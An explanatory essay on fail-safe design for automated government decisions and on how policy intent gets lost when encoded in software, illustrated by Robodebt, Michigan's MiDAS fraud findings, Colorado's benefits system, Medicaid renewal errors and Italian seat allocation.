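# Fail-safe design in automated government decisions and the faithful encoding of policy in software

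## What it means for an automated decision to fail safe

Government agencies use software to help decide who receives a pension, how much tax a person owes and whether a driver keeps a licence. Such software fails safe if, when something goes wrong, it leaves the people affected in a condition that the designers chose in advance because it does little harm and officials can undo it. The idea comes from engineering, where it mostly concerns machines that break. In public administration, a working system that applies a wrong rule is more troublesome than one that breaks, so safety depends heavily on encoding the law and the policy behind it correctly.

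### What software does in an administrative decision

An administrative decision is a decision that an official or agency makes about a particular person or business under a legal power. Granting a disability pension, setting its rate and cancelling it are all administrative decisions. An adverse decision, such as a refusal, cut, suspension or demand for repayment, leaves the person or business worse off. To make an administrative decision, someone has to establish the facts, work out their legal consequences and make any choice the law leaves open.

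Software can take over any part of that work. *Automated Decision Making* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide for Australian federal agencies, describes some systems that only gather facts, for instance by matching a person's file against data from other sources. Others summarise a case, show an official the relevant legislation, recommend an outcome or make the decision themselves. Australian agencies automate decisions in social services, taxation, aged care and veterans' entitlements, according to *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, in the trade magazine IDM.

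The boundaries between these roles are less clear than they seem. An official who has two minutes to approve a finished debt calculation is formally the decision-maker, but the software has determined nearly all of the outcome. The term "automated decision system" therefore covers software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person.

Systems also differ in where their logic comes from. In a rule-based system, people write the rules, such as one that refuses applicants younger than the pension age. The Ombudsman's example is a program that calculates a payment from a formula in legislation. In a learned system, developers supply past cases and a goal, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its outputs serve that goal. The output is often a score, such as the probability that a claim contains an error. A learned model could only add error to a pension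 rate that the statute already fixes, but learned models suit tasks for which no statute supplies a formula. For example, *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites research on choosing which industrial plants to inspect for water pollution, where machine learning could help inspectors identify up to 600 percent more violators.

A lawyer can compare a hand-written rule with the section of the act it carries out, but a learned model usually has no line that corresponds to a section. The problem of intent remains because developers still have to choose the model's goal. Coglianese and Lai point out that learning algorithms work only when their goals are stated "clearly and with mathematical precision", and they count this as a gain for accountability. It is a gain if the goal is right, but a model trained to find claims like those that officials cancelled in the past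 will repeat those officials' mistakes.

### Where the idea of failing safe comes from

The railway signal is the textbook example of fail-safe design. A battery sends current along the rails to a relay, an electrically operated switch, and the signal can show "proceed" only while the current holds that relay in position. When a train enters the section of track, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay and the signal goes to "stop". A broken rail or a dead battery has the same effect.

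Engineers call this the closed circuit principle. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Principle, closed circuit*, defines it as a design in which loss of current makes the controlled function "assume its most restrictive condition". The Code's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (2023) require American railroads to follow it in almost every control circuit that affects train safety. Designers don't have to predict which part will break, because a "proceed" signal requires continuous proof that the track is clear, and any interruption of that proof produces a "stop" signal.

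This works because a stopped train is close to harmless. *Positive Train Control Systems* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, can therefore define a "safe state" strictly, as one that cannot cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment when the system fails. Few administrative decisions have such a state. Stopping a pension may leave someone unable to pay the rent, and continuing it in error may leave them with a debt. Designers of a benefits system therefore have to settle for a condition that does little harm and that an official can reverse. Where a decision could seriously harm people, the Commonwealth Ombudsman asks for a plan, prepared in advance, for correcting errors, and for more scrutiny than where the effect is short and easier to reverse.

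Computer security adopted the term and narrowed it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which Massacci reprints and criticises in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. Under this principle, a user gets access to a file only if a rule expressly permits it. Part of the reasoning was that this makes mistakes easier to detect. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to lock out someone with a right to enter, who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed.

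Massacci objects that refusal is safe only under the unstated assumption that people use the system to get information. Refusing someone an extra file leaves them no worse off than before, but refusing someone who needs to control a physical process may leave them much worse off. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a flood of hostile network traffic cut heating controllers off from the internet. The controllers kept rebooting in failed attempts to restore the connection, until the heating shut down and residents spent a freezing week without it.

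Refusing whenever there is doubt is called failing closed, and it can conflict with failing safe. When a fire cuts the power to an electronic lock, a door that fails closed stays locked and protects the building's contents, while a door that fails safe unlocks and lets people out. A benefits system fails closed if it withholds money whenever it cannot confirm entitlement. The detection argument from 1975 is also weaker here, because a pensioner will notice a missing payment but may well assume that the agency had the right to stop it.

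A system can also keep running in a reduced mode. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), trains may still pass through a rail junction when the mechanical locking that prevents conflicting movements is broken and no electrical equivalent protects the route. Staff must first spike, clamp or block every track switch on the route in position, and trains must then keep to restricted speed until the locking is repaired. An agency does something similar if it keeps paying everyone at the last confirmed rate, handles urgent claims by hand and postpones adverse decisions until the software works again.

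### Breakdowns and wrong instructions

All of these designs respond to breakdowns, such as a power cut, a crashed server, a data feed that stops, or a date of birth missing from a file. In a breakdown the system departs from its specification, and engineers can make this detectable through signs such as a request timeout, an error message, or a rising count of unprocessed cases. Once the fault is detected, the system can move to its safe state.

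Software that follows a wrong rule may show no sign of failure. Suppose the programmers of a pension system receive a rule that counts a housing subsidy as income, although the statute exempts it. The software adds the subsidy, reduces the pension and prints a letter with correct arithmetic. No process times out, and a backup server running the same program produces the same figure. Automatic alarms compare what a system does with what its specification requires, and in this case the two agree. Engineers call this a latent design flaw, meaning a wrong rule, present from the start, that makes software decide wrongly while working as designed. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged annual income, is the best-known case. Because the software contains only the rule it was given and cannot check it against the statute, people normally have to discover the error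 through a complaint, an appeal, an audit or a chance check by an official.

In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2020) distinguishes reliability from safety. A reliable component always does what its requirements specify. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and a perfectly reliable component can contribute to an accident if its requirements call for the wrong behaviour. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, for which it was unsuitable, causing an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

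Testing can therefore show that a program is consistent with its requirements, but not that the requirements are right. The same limit applies to formal verification, which proves that consistency mathematically. Leveson observes from four decades of work that, among hundreds of software-related accidents, none came from the faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe.

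The logical point applies fully to a benefits office, since it holds for any program and any specification. The observation about accidents is weaker evidence here because it concerns physical systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, and the programmers of a benefits system may make more plain coding mistakes than the programmers of a flight computer. An agency also has an advantage over Leveson's engineers, because it can check at least part of its specification against a binding text. The engineers must work out safe requirements from the behaviour of the physical world, including conditions nobody has thought of.

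Some breakdowns lead to wrong decisions. Leveson traces most accidents from unsafe control actions to a mismatch between the controller's model of a situation and the situation itself, as when flight software registers a stall that is not happening. On railways, rust or dirt on the rails can keep a train's wheels from making proper contact, so current still reaches the relay as if the track were empty. The Code of Federal Regulations requires railroads that know of such conditions to take other precautions. In a benefits agency, the model is the person's file. If an income report is lying unopened in the post room, a rule that treats "no report on file" as "this person did not report" will suspend the person's benefits. The suspension will look ordinary, and no error message will appear.

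### From policy intent to the running system

A wrong instruction can enter at several points. Lawmakers begin with a policy intent, the result they want, and drafters turn it into a statute. The agency writes operational policy, which tells staff how to apply the statute. Analysts convert that policy into business rules, the written logic that programmers turn into code. Operations staff then run the code on real data, along with the forms, letters and scanners used with it. People at each step may see little more than the document from the step before.

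The following rule about reporting income is invented, but each of the faults is an easy one to make.

| Stage | The rule at this stage | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy intent | People with earnings should report them promptly | Nobody has settled what "promptly" means |
| Statute | The agency may suspend a payment if the recipient, without reasonable excuse, does not report income within 14 days after receiving a notice | The duty also catches people who have no earnings |
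| Operational policy | Suspend if no report arrives within 14 days of receipt, unless the recipient has phoned with an excuse | "May" has become an order, and an excuse counts only by phone |
| Business rules | Suspend if no report is on file within 14 days of the notice's issue date | The clock starts too early, and the excuse has disappeared |
| Code | Suspend when days since issue ≥ 14 | The suspension comes a day before the business rules allow |
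| Running system | The program checks scanned reports every night | Paper reports wait three days for scanning |

The last stage can also go wrong years after launch, when lawmakers amend the statute but nobody updates the code. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025) highlights an Australian example, the automatic cancellation of income support under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

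Three questions help to locate a fault in the chain, and they need different people to answer them.

- **Does the code match the business rules?** Testers can find out by running sample cases through the software. In the example they would catch the early suspension, and nothing else.
- **Do the business rules match the law?** Someone has to read the rules against the statute itself, since the operational policy in between may already be wrong. This comparison exposes the wrong starting date, the missing excuse and the lost "may".
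- **Does the law match the intent?** Here the fault lies with the statute, and only lawmakers can cure it. An agency that dislikes the burden on people without earnings cannot simply encode the law it thinks Parliament meant to pass. It can use whatever discretion the statute leaves it, and it can ask for an amendment.

A good answer to one question is little evidence of a good answer to the others. Suppose the agency issues a notice on 1 March and the recipient gets it on 4 March. The code suspends the payment on 15 March. Testers find the fault and programmers move the suspension to 16 March, so the software now passes every test that anyone could derive from the business rules. But the statute gives the recipient until the end of 18 March, so the earliest lawful suspension is on 19 March, and even then only if there is no reasonable excuse and the agency has considered the matter and decided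 to suspend. None of the three questions covers the scanning delay, because it arises in the handling of data, not in any of the rules.

### Why one wrong line matters so much

A wrong line of code affects everyone it covers from the day the agency starts using it, whereas an official who misreads the statute affects only one caseload, perhaps a few hundred people, and colleagues may still be reading it correctly.

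Automation can concentrate errors even when it doesn't change their expected number. Suppose officials decide 100,000 recipients' cases separately, with an independent 1 percent chance of error in each. The expected number of wrong decisions is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose one line of code decides all the cases, with a 1 percent chance that the line is wrong. The expected number is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or 100,000. An agency that can staff an appeals office for 1,000 mistakes a year has no way to hear 100,000 appeals that arrive in the same month.

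Uniform errors are also harder to notice. When officials decide similar cases differently, two neighbours in the same position can compare their letters, see that one of them has lost money and ask why. If software has cut both payments by the same wrong amount, comparing the letters won't expose the error.

The calculation makes human officials look more reliable than they are, because their errors are not really independent. Coglianese and Lai list biases that people share and that groups can amplify, and they note that the results of American disability claims differ markedly from one official to another. They also argue, fairly, that correcting a common algorithm may be easier than retraining a large staff. Scale can then work in the public's favour, because a corrected line of code reaches everyone at once. However, the correction applies only to future decisions and cannot be made until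 somebody discovers the fault. For past decisions, the agency must find each person it underpaid or wrongly pursued, work out what it owes them, and pay it.

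## How policy is lost on its way into code

Policy has been lost on its way into code in at least six documented ways. Programmers have settled policy questions without authorisation. Systems have applied a rule to a whole household when the law applies it to each person. Agencies have replaced a legal test with something easier to measure. Code has omitted conditions and exceptions. Some provisions allow several readings, and whoever writes the code has to pick one, often without telling anyone. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the code did what the agency wanted, which was unlawful.

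A single system can contain several of these latent design flaws. Outdated code and language models that write code bring errors of their own.

### Programmers who make policy

The Colorado Benefits Management System determined who in the state was eligible for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron reported in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. The count comes from notes the state issued when it corrected the system's decision tables, which hold the policy, so it probably omits wrong rules that nobody had yet noticed. Deloitte consultants who reviewed the system in 2005 found 175 defects in the Medicaid table alone.

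One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appear in neither federal nor state law. Another denied it to pregnant women on the ground that they were "not in an approved facility". A third stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system also made errors in claimants' favor, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law requires. Because the errors went in both directions, they seem to reflect ignorance more than hostility to claimants.

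The state's own programmers filled in the decision tables, and a private company built only the engine that runs the rules, so outsourcing does not explain the changes in policy. Citron argues that programmers change policy without meaning to because programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than English, few programmers know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are much easier to code than a weighing of several factors. For example, federal food stamp law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer with a deadline might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

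This is a legal problem as well as a technical one because American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before it binds anyone. A programmer who guesses at a missing detail makes a rule that binds every applicant without either step. Citron adds that officials do this too. Front-line staff develop habits for dealing with ambiguous policies, and an agency may then automate those habits.

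Citron reports hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations in Colorado. The state auditor found at least one error in 72 percent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 percent of a sample of Medicaid cases, although some of those errors may have come from bad data rather than bad rules.

Caseworkers started entering fictitious facts to make the system produce the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of these workarounds. The workarounds suggest that staff distrusted the system fairly often and had no proper way to overrule it. This is some evidence against Citron's use of Colorado to argue that human review adds little because people tend to trust a computer's answer, though caseworkers did formally approve these decisions. Even errors that people noticed could remain in the system. The *Denver Post* reported the cancer rule in May 2005,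 but the state didn't correct it until March 2007.

Officials can also drop a policy because of software before anyone writes code. According to a legal services worker whom Citron cites, technology specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. Comparing the code with the statute would not reveal this kind of loss, because the policy was never written into the statute or the manual.

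### A rule applied to the wrong unit

Every legal rule applies to a unit, such as a person, a couple, a household or a payment period. A program that uses the wrong unit can reach the wrong result even if every threshold is right.

American states ran into this in 2023, when they began reviewing everyone on Medicaid after a three-year pause during the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal rules require a state to first check data it already holds, such as wage records, and to renew coverage automatically for anyone the data show still qualifies. The state must assess each person separately because income limits are higher for children than for adults. Some states were assessing families as a whole without allowing for that difference, as CBS News' *Qualify for Medicaid?* explains. When a household did not pass, the software sent the family a request for more information and dropped every member if nobody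 replied, according to an Associated Press report in KFF Health News' *Medicaid To Be Reinstated For Nearly 500,000 People Mistakenly Removed*.

Suppose a mother with two children has an income of $2,400 a month in a state where the monthly limit is $2,000 for an adult and $3,500 for a child. The state should renew the children's coverage at once and write to the mother only about her own. A system that checks eligibility by household instead fails the whole family and sends one letter. The mother may not answer because she knows she earns too much. All three would then lose their coverage, even though the state's own files already showed that the children qualified.

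The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, wrote to every state about the problem on August 30, 2023. Thirty states had reported having it by September 21, and nearly 500,000 children and other people were to regain their coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). States had to stop removing affected people for missing paperwork unless they could ensure that no eligible person lost coverage because of the fault. Requiring this before the software was fixed was sensible, since the federal Medicaid director expected some states to need months to correct it.

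The states could have found the error without waiting for a complaint, because they held both the income data and the list of people they had removed for not replying. They could have searched that list for children whose recorded family income was below the children's limit. If the software had worked correctly, there would have been none. Sample cases of adults living alone would not have exposed the error, because in those cases the household and the individual are the same.

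### A proxy in place of the legal test

Some legal tests depend on facts that no database contains. Whether someone committed fraud depends on what they knew and intended, so an agency that wants to automate fraud decisions has to base them on other data.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency inferred intent to mislead from a claimant's answers to a form, or from the lack of them. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' records with what employers reported and sent a questionnaire when it found a discrepancy. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described what followed in its opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Claimants had 10 days to respond online, or 14 days on paper. If they did not, the system recorded that they had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. If they did respond,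 certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that the false information was unintentional. MiDAS was not programmed to determine intent. After a finding, it sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment, and if nobody appealed within 30 days, it intercepted tax refunds. The agency could then garnish wages.

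Patti Jo Cahoo's case shows why failing to answer a questionnaire is weak evidence of intent to defraud. Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to Cahoo's online account, which people have little reason to visit once they stop claiming benefits. A year later the agency issued a finding of fraud because Cahoo had not answered, and demanded $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

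The agency, not the software company that built MiDAS, supplied and controlled the business rules, which took the form of "logic trees". The code correctly implemented those rules, which did not match the law. A consulting firm had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that the agency make clear to claimants that they had to answer. The agency's new form did not warn claimants that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

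The error rates cited for MiDAS measure different things. The best known comes from an early state review of some of the cases, which found the system wrong 93 percent of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8 percent of the fraud findings that reached an appeal had survived it, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Neither number is a good estimate for the whole system, because the review covered only some of the cases and people who appeal are likely to have better cases than those who do not.

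The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the fullest count, which the agency made itself. Reviewers examined 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. They reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had also played a part, for a total of about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent. The gap between the two rates suggests that human review may have helped, but it does not measure the value of that review, because cases were not assigned at random and staff could make their findings from the same logic trees.

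According to the same document, most reversals occurred because the claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases the software correctly identified an overpayment but was wrong about intent, the only thing that separates fraud from a mistake.

Michigan used a second proxy. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement depended on weekly earnings, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Someone who had earned all of the quarter's wages before losing a job therefore appeared to have worked while claiming benefits. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 findings in the cases that involved staff, and 72 percent of those reversals were due to this averaging, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*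 (2017). By then the US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice.

Appeals were the obvious warning, because when more than nine in ten contested findings are overturned, the rule is probably wrong. Another warning, which Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, came when the claimants' lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud claims.

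The courts took most of a decade to deal with the consequences. In an early settlement, the state agreed to suspend collection and review its findings, and the legislature later banned fraud determinations based solely on discrepancies found by a computer. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people could sue the state for damages over due process violations where state law gave them no other remedy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). A $20 million settlement received final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By Carr's account, about 3,000 people share it, out of roughly 40,000 the system had wrongly accused, though the state had separately refunded money it took from others. The individual supervisors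 escaped liability because a federal appeals court ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Conditions and exceptions that drop out

A missing condition is harder to see than a wrong one because there is no line of code to look at. It is most likely to go unnoticed in a formula with many inputs, where each input affects only some people and nobody can work out the right answer by hand.

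Arkansas adopted such a formula in January 2016 to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities should receive. Nurses had previously set the hours after an assessment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes the new method, in which an assessor records a person's condition and an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups allocates the hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for claimants, lists some of the facts that count, including diabetes, cerebral palsy, pressure sores, the use of a ventilator and the help a person needs with eating. If the program leaves out one of these, it may put the person in a group with fewer hours, and the later steps will still run normally.

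That happened at least twice. In 2018 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored diabetes problems. He also reported that the vendor had miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

Miscoding accounts for only part of the Arkansas dispute. The plaintiffs in one lawsuit alleged that the switch had cut their care by an average of 43 percent (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia), and much of that could have come from the formula working as its designers intended. Officials called the new assessment more objective and said many people had gained hours, while recipients complained that the state could not produce data on either increases or cuts (*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, University of Michigan IHPI). The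 state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the formula. In May 2018 a judge stopped all use of the formula until the department adopted it properly, because the department had applied it to about 8,000 people without giving the public adequate notice (Associated Press, 2018).

The ruling was about procedure, but notice also helps people find errors. A doctor who reads a published list of the diagnoses that affect the result may see that diabetes is missing. Without such a list, the best sign of an error is a change in the hours of someone whose health has not changed. The Legal Aid guide suggests that claimants look at the previous year's assessment, and the department could have made the same comparison for everyone before sending any letters.

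An application form can also omit exceptions, and a review of the eligibility rules will not find the omission. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for public assistance through a website whose menu had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. Citron notes that this requirement left eligibility workers unable to correct the problem. New York's system had no menu entry for "battered qualifying alien", a category of immigrant who could receive food stamps. People excluded this way never appear in the refusal statistics because they cannot apply. An agency can detect the fault by listing every category that the statute recognises and looking for any with no applications.

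Code can also contain a condition that the law does not. California's system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 elderly or disabled people because they had not gone through an annual review, according to a class action that Citron describes. Neither federal nor state law required one.

### A silent choice between readings

In the cases so far, a careful reader could have found the right answer in the law, but sometimes the text does not settle it. An official who meets an unclear provision can ask a lawyer or leave the point open until a case depends on it, but someone must choose an interpretation before a program can run.

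In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) measured with unusual precision what choosing one reading of a legal provision over another can do. Coppola wrote Italy's rules for distributing seats in the Chamber of Deputies as a program, then ran different readings of one provision on the actual votes from the 2022 general election.

The provision concerns 245 seats allocated in proportion to votes. The law first sets how many seats each party or coalition gets nationally, then distributes them among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party gets one seat for each full quota of votes it received, and the leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders. A party that has already reached its national total gets none of the leftover seats. Each clause is clear on its own, but the text does not specify when to check whether a party has reached its total.

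The order in which officials allocate leftover seats can affect who is elected. Suppose the north and the south each have one leftover seat, party X has the largest remainder in both, and X is one seat short of its national total. If officials start in the north, X takes the northern seat, reaches its total, and leaves the southern seat to party Y. If they start in the south, X takes the southern seat and Y takes the northern one. Each party ends up with the same number of seats either way, but different people go to parliament.

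An earlier analysis of the text, by Crafa, had found three readings. Coppola's results for them were as follows.

| Reading | When to check a party's national total | Result on the 2022 votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Before each leftover seat, completing one constituency before starting the next | Four deputies lose their seats to four others, compared with reading C |
| B | Before each leftover seat, after giving out the fully paid seats everywhere | Two seats that no rule in the text can fill |
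| C (official practice) | Once, after giving out the fully paid seats everywhere, with surpluses corrected at the end | Agrees with the official result, by name, on 389 of the 391 seats in the model |

Reading A also depends on the order of the constituencies. Reversing the order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different sets of deputies. In the runs that follow the documented order, each party gets the same number of seats under A as under C. But 29 percent of the random orders left one or two seats empty, and another 9 percent shifted seats between parties. No returning officer would order the constituencies at random, so these percentages show how much the text leaves open, not how likely such results are.

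Coppola calls the readings "admissible" only as computations. A court might well conclude that C is the only lawful one, given past practice and the constitution. But a programmer working only from the statute would not find that answer, which comes from manuals and tradition. The first version of Coppola's own program handled three other points differently from the officials, which Coppola discovered by comparing the results with the published names and then checking the official minutes. For instance, the statute refers to "all the lists" in one calculation, but officials count only the lists admitted to the distribution. A benefits agency coding a new entitlement has no published list of correct answers to compare with.

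Nobody has shown that an Italian official chose a reading carelessly, so the Italian evidence shows what a silent choice could change. Coppola points to a case in which software did change an outcome. In New South Wales local elections, the law did not make clear which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates were elected at the same count. The official specification contradicted itself on this point, and the certified software followed the defective version, which changed the result of a council election.

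If two competent teams independently code the same section and get different results, or if one program gives a different answer when it processes the same records in a different order, the text or the specification is probably ambiguous or incomplete. Someone with legal authority then needs to choose a reading and write it down.

### Code that matches an unlawful intent

Robodebt, the Australian scheme mentioned above, is the strongest counterexample to the idea that faithful encoding is enough. The welfare agency wanted to find people who had under-reported their income and recover the overpayments cheaply. It obtained annual income figures from the tax office, divided them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and claimed a debt where the average was higher than the income a person had reported. The software did this as the agency intended. But entitlement depended on what the person had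 actually earned in each fortnight, which can't be worked out from an annual figure.

A simplified example shows how the debts arose. Suppose that a person on benefit may earn $150 a fortnight freely and loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Someone earns $1,300 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then lives on benefit for 13 fortnights with no earnings. That person has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The tax office's figure for the year is 13 × $1,300 = $16,900, which averages $650 a fortnight. The benefit should then, apparently, have been lower by

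(650 − 150) × 0.5 = $250 a fortnight,

and over 13 fortnights the system invents a debt of $3,250.

Averaging doesn't always overstate what people owe. The following three people each earned $16,900 in the year, received benefit for the same 13 fortnights at a rate of at least $575, and reported no earnings.

| Actual earnings | True overpayment | Overpayment by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| $1,300 a fortnight before the claim, nothing on benefit | $0 | $3,250 |
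| $650 every fortnight | $3,250 | $3,250 |
| Nothing before the claim, $1,300 a fortnight on benefit | $7,475 | $3,250 |

The method is right for the steady earner, wrongly calculates a debt for the honest one, and misses more than half of the third's debt. Casual and seasonal work is common among people who move on and off benefits, so assuming steady earnings was especially inappropriate for this group.

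The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way would need a change in the law, and that the proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of the A$112 million from an earlier class action settlement.

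Comparing the code with the agency's policy would not have caught this, because the two agreed. Encoding the policy faithfully is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Someone also has to check the statute to see whether the agency may lawfully do what it intends. The legal advice of 2014 was a sign of the problem here, and people's own payslips, which often contradicted the debt, were a later one.

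The Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission* (2022) to the Royal Commission argues that better design could have prevented much of the harm anyway. If the agency had published its rules, outsiders could have shown from the start that averaging was flawed. If each letter had set out the calculation, including the assumption that income was constant, recipients would have known what to dispute. The second point seems strong to me as far as it goes, because a person who had earned nothing for six months would spot that assumption at once.

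Publication would also have helped by giving lawyers and researchers something to take to court, since warnings inside the government had achieved little.

### Whether these were failures of translation at all

A critic could accept every fact above and still object that the real causes were bad management and politics. On this view, an agency that wants to save money will find a way with or without software, and better encoding treats only a symptom.

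Robodebt supports the objection, because better programmers would not have changed the priorities of the department's leaders. Internal staff and external advisers tried several times to raise concerns about the scheme's legality and effects. The Australasian Society for Computers and Law and UNSW Allens Hub conclude that the leaders consistently put a ministerial objective ahead of legal limits and their duty of care.

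Michigan's experience partly supports this. Carr notes that the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties. Its consultants urged it to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination". Those pressures help explain why the agency wanted a rule that found fraud easily. Even so, the rule was a mistranslation, because it replaced "intentionally misled" with "did not reply". A lawyer who read the logic trees beside the statute could have seen this without knowing anything about the agency's finances.

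The other cases fit the objection less well. Thirty states, under governments of both parties, reported the same fault in their Medicaid renewals, which is hard to attribute to any one government's motives. Colorado's programming errors granted benefits as well as withholding them, although the two-year wait for a correction to the cancer rule was certainly a failure of management. Even the best-run office would face the gap in Italy's electoral law.

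The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If nobody wants the error, as in the Medicaid renewals, it may be enough to compare the rules with the law and report the findings to someone who can change the code. If the people in charge want what the error produces, they can ignore the comparison, so the check has to come from someone they cannot overrule, such as a court, an auditor or an ombudsman.

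## Choosing what happens when the system is in doubt

An outside check takes time, and payments fall due in the meantime. Before launch, an agency therefore has to choose a safe state, which is what the system does by default when a record is missing, two databases disagree or someone suspects that a rule is wrong. It has to choose separately for each type of decision, because approving by default protects a pensioner whose payment is in doubt but could also let someone buy a gun who is barred from owning one.

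### What each option costs

| Option | If the person is entitled | If the person is not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the current entitlement | No harm | The public overpays until someone reviews the case, and the person may end up in debt |
| Grant provisionally | Help arrives at once | The public may never get the money back |
| Hold the application | The person waits with nothing | Little is lost |
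| Refer to an official | Depends on what happens during the wait | Depends on what happens during the wait |
| Refuse or stop | The person loses the money and has to appeal | Nothing is lost |

Referring a case to an official is only part of a safe state, because the case can wait for months and the agency still has to decide whether to pay in the meantime.

Continuing a benefit is usually the mildest option, because the agency can stop paying next month if the doubt proves justified, but it can still harm the recipient. Britain's Carer's Allowance stops entirely once a carer's weekly earnings pass a limit. The Department for Work and Pensions received automatic alerts when carers exceeded the limit, but it left many of the alerts uninvestigated and kept paying. Some carers later received demands to repay thousands of pounds. To continue payments safely, an agency has to tell the person about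 the doubt at once, review the case quickly, and write off any overpayment caused by its own delay.

Provisional grants work best when the agency knows who the person is and can find them again. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American states paid unemployment claims quickly, including many filed by thieves using other people's identities. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated in 2023 that fraudulent claims had cost $100 billion to $135 billion.

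When a gun buyer's background check is unfinished, allowing the sale is the more dangerous default. Under US federal law, a dealer may complete a sale if the FBI has not finished the check within three business days. In April 2015, the FBI had not yet found the record of a drug arrest that would have blocked a sale to Dylann Roof. The dealer sold Roof the pistol after the three days had passed, and in June Roof killed nine people in a church in Charleston. The deadline keeps the government from blocking lawful sales by never finishing the check. But waiting another week usually only delays a lawful purchase, while a sale that should have been blocked can lead to deaths that no later review can undo.

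### A rule for the choice

Suppose that software proposes to stop a benefit, and the agency can either stop it now or keep paying until an official has reviewed the case. Let q be the chance that stopping is wrong, H the harm of wrongly stopping, and C the cost of wrongly continuing until the review. Stopping now has an expected cost of qH, because it does harm only if the person is entitled. Continuing has an expected cost of (1 − q)C, because it wastes money only if the person is not. The agency should hold the adverse decision when

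(1 − q)C < qH, which is the same as q > C / (C + H).

Suppose a benefit pays $800 a month and a review takes two months, so C is $1,600. A tenant without savings who wrongly loses the benefit may fall behind on rent and be evicted, so suppose H is $14,400. The threshold is then 1,600 / 16,000, or 10 percent. An agency that is 85 percent sure the person is not entitled should still keep paying until the review is finished, because the remaining 15 percent chance that the person is entitled is above the threshold.

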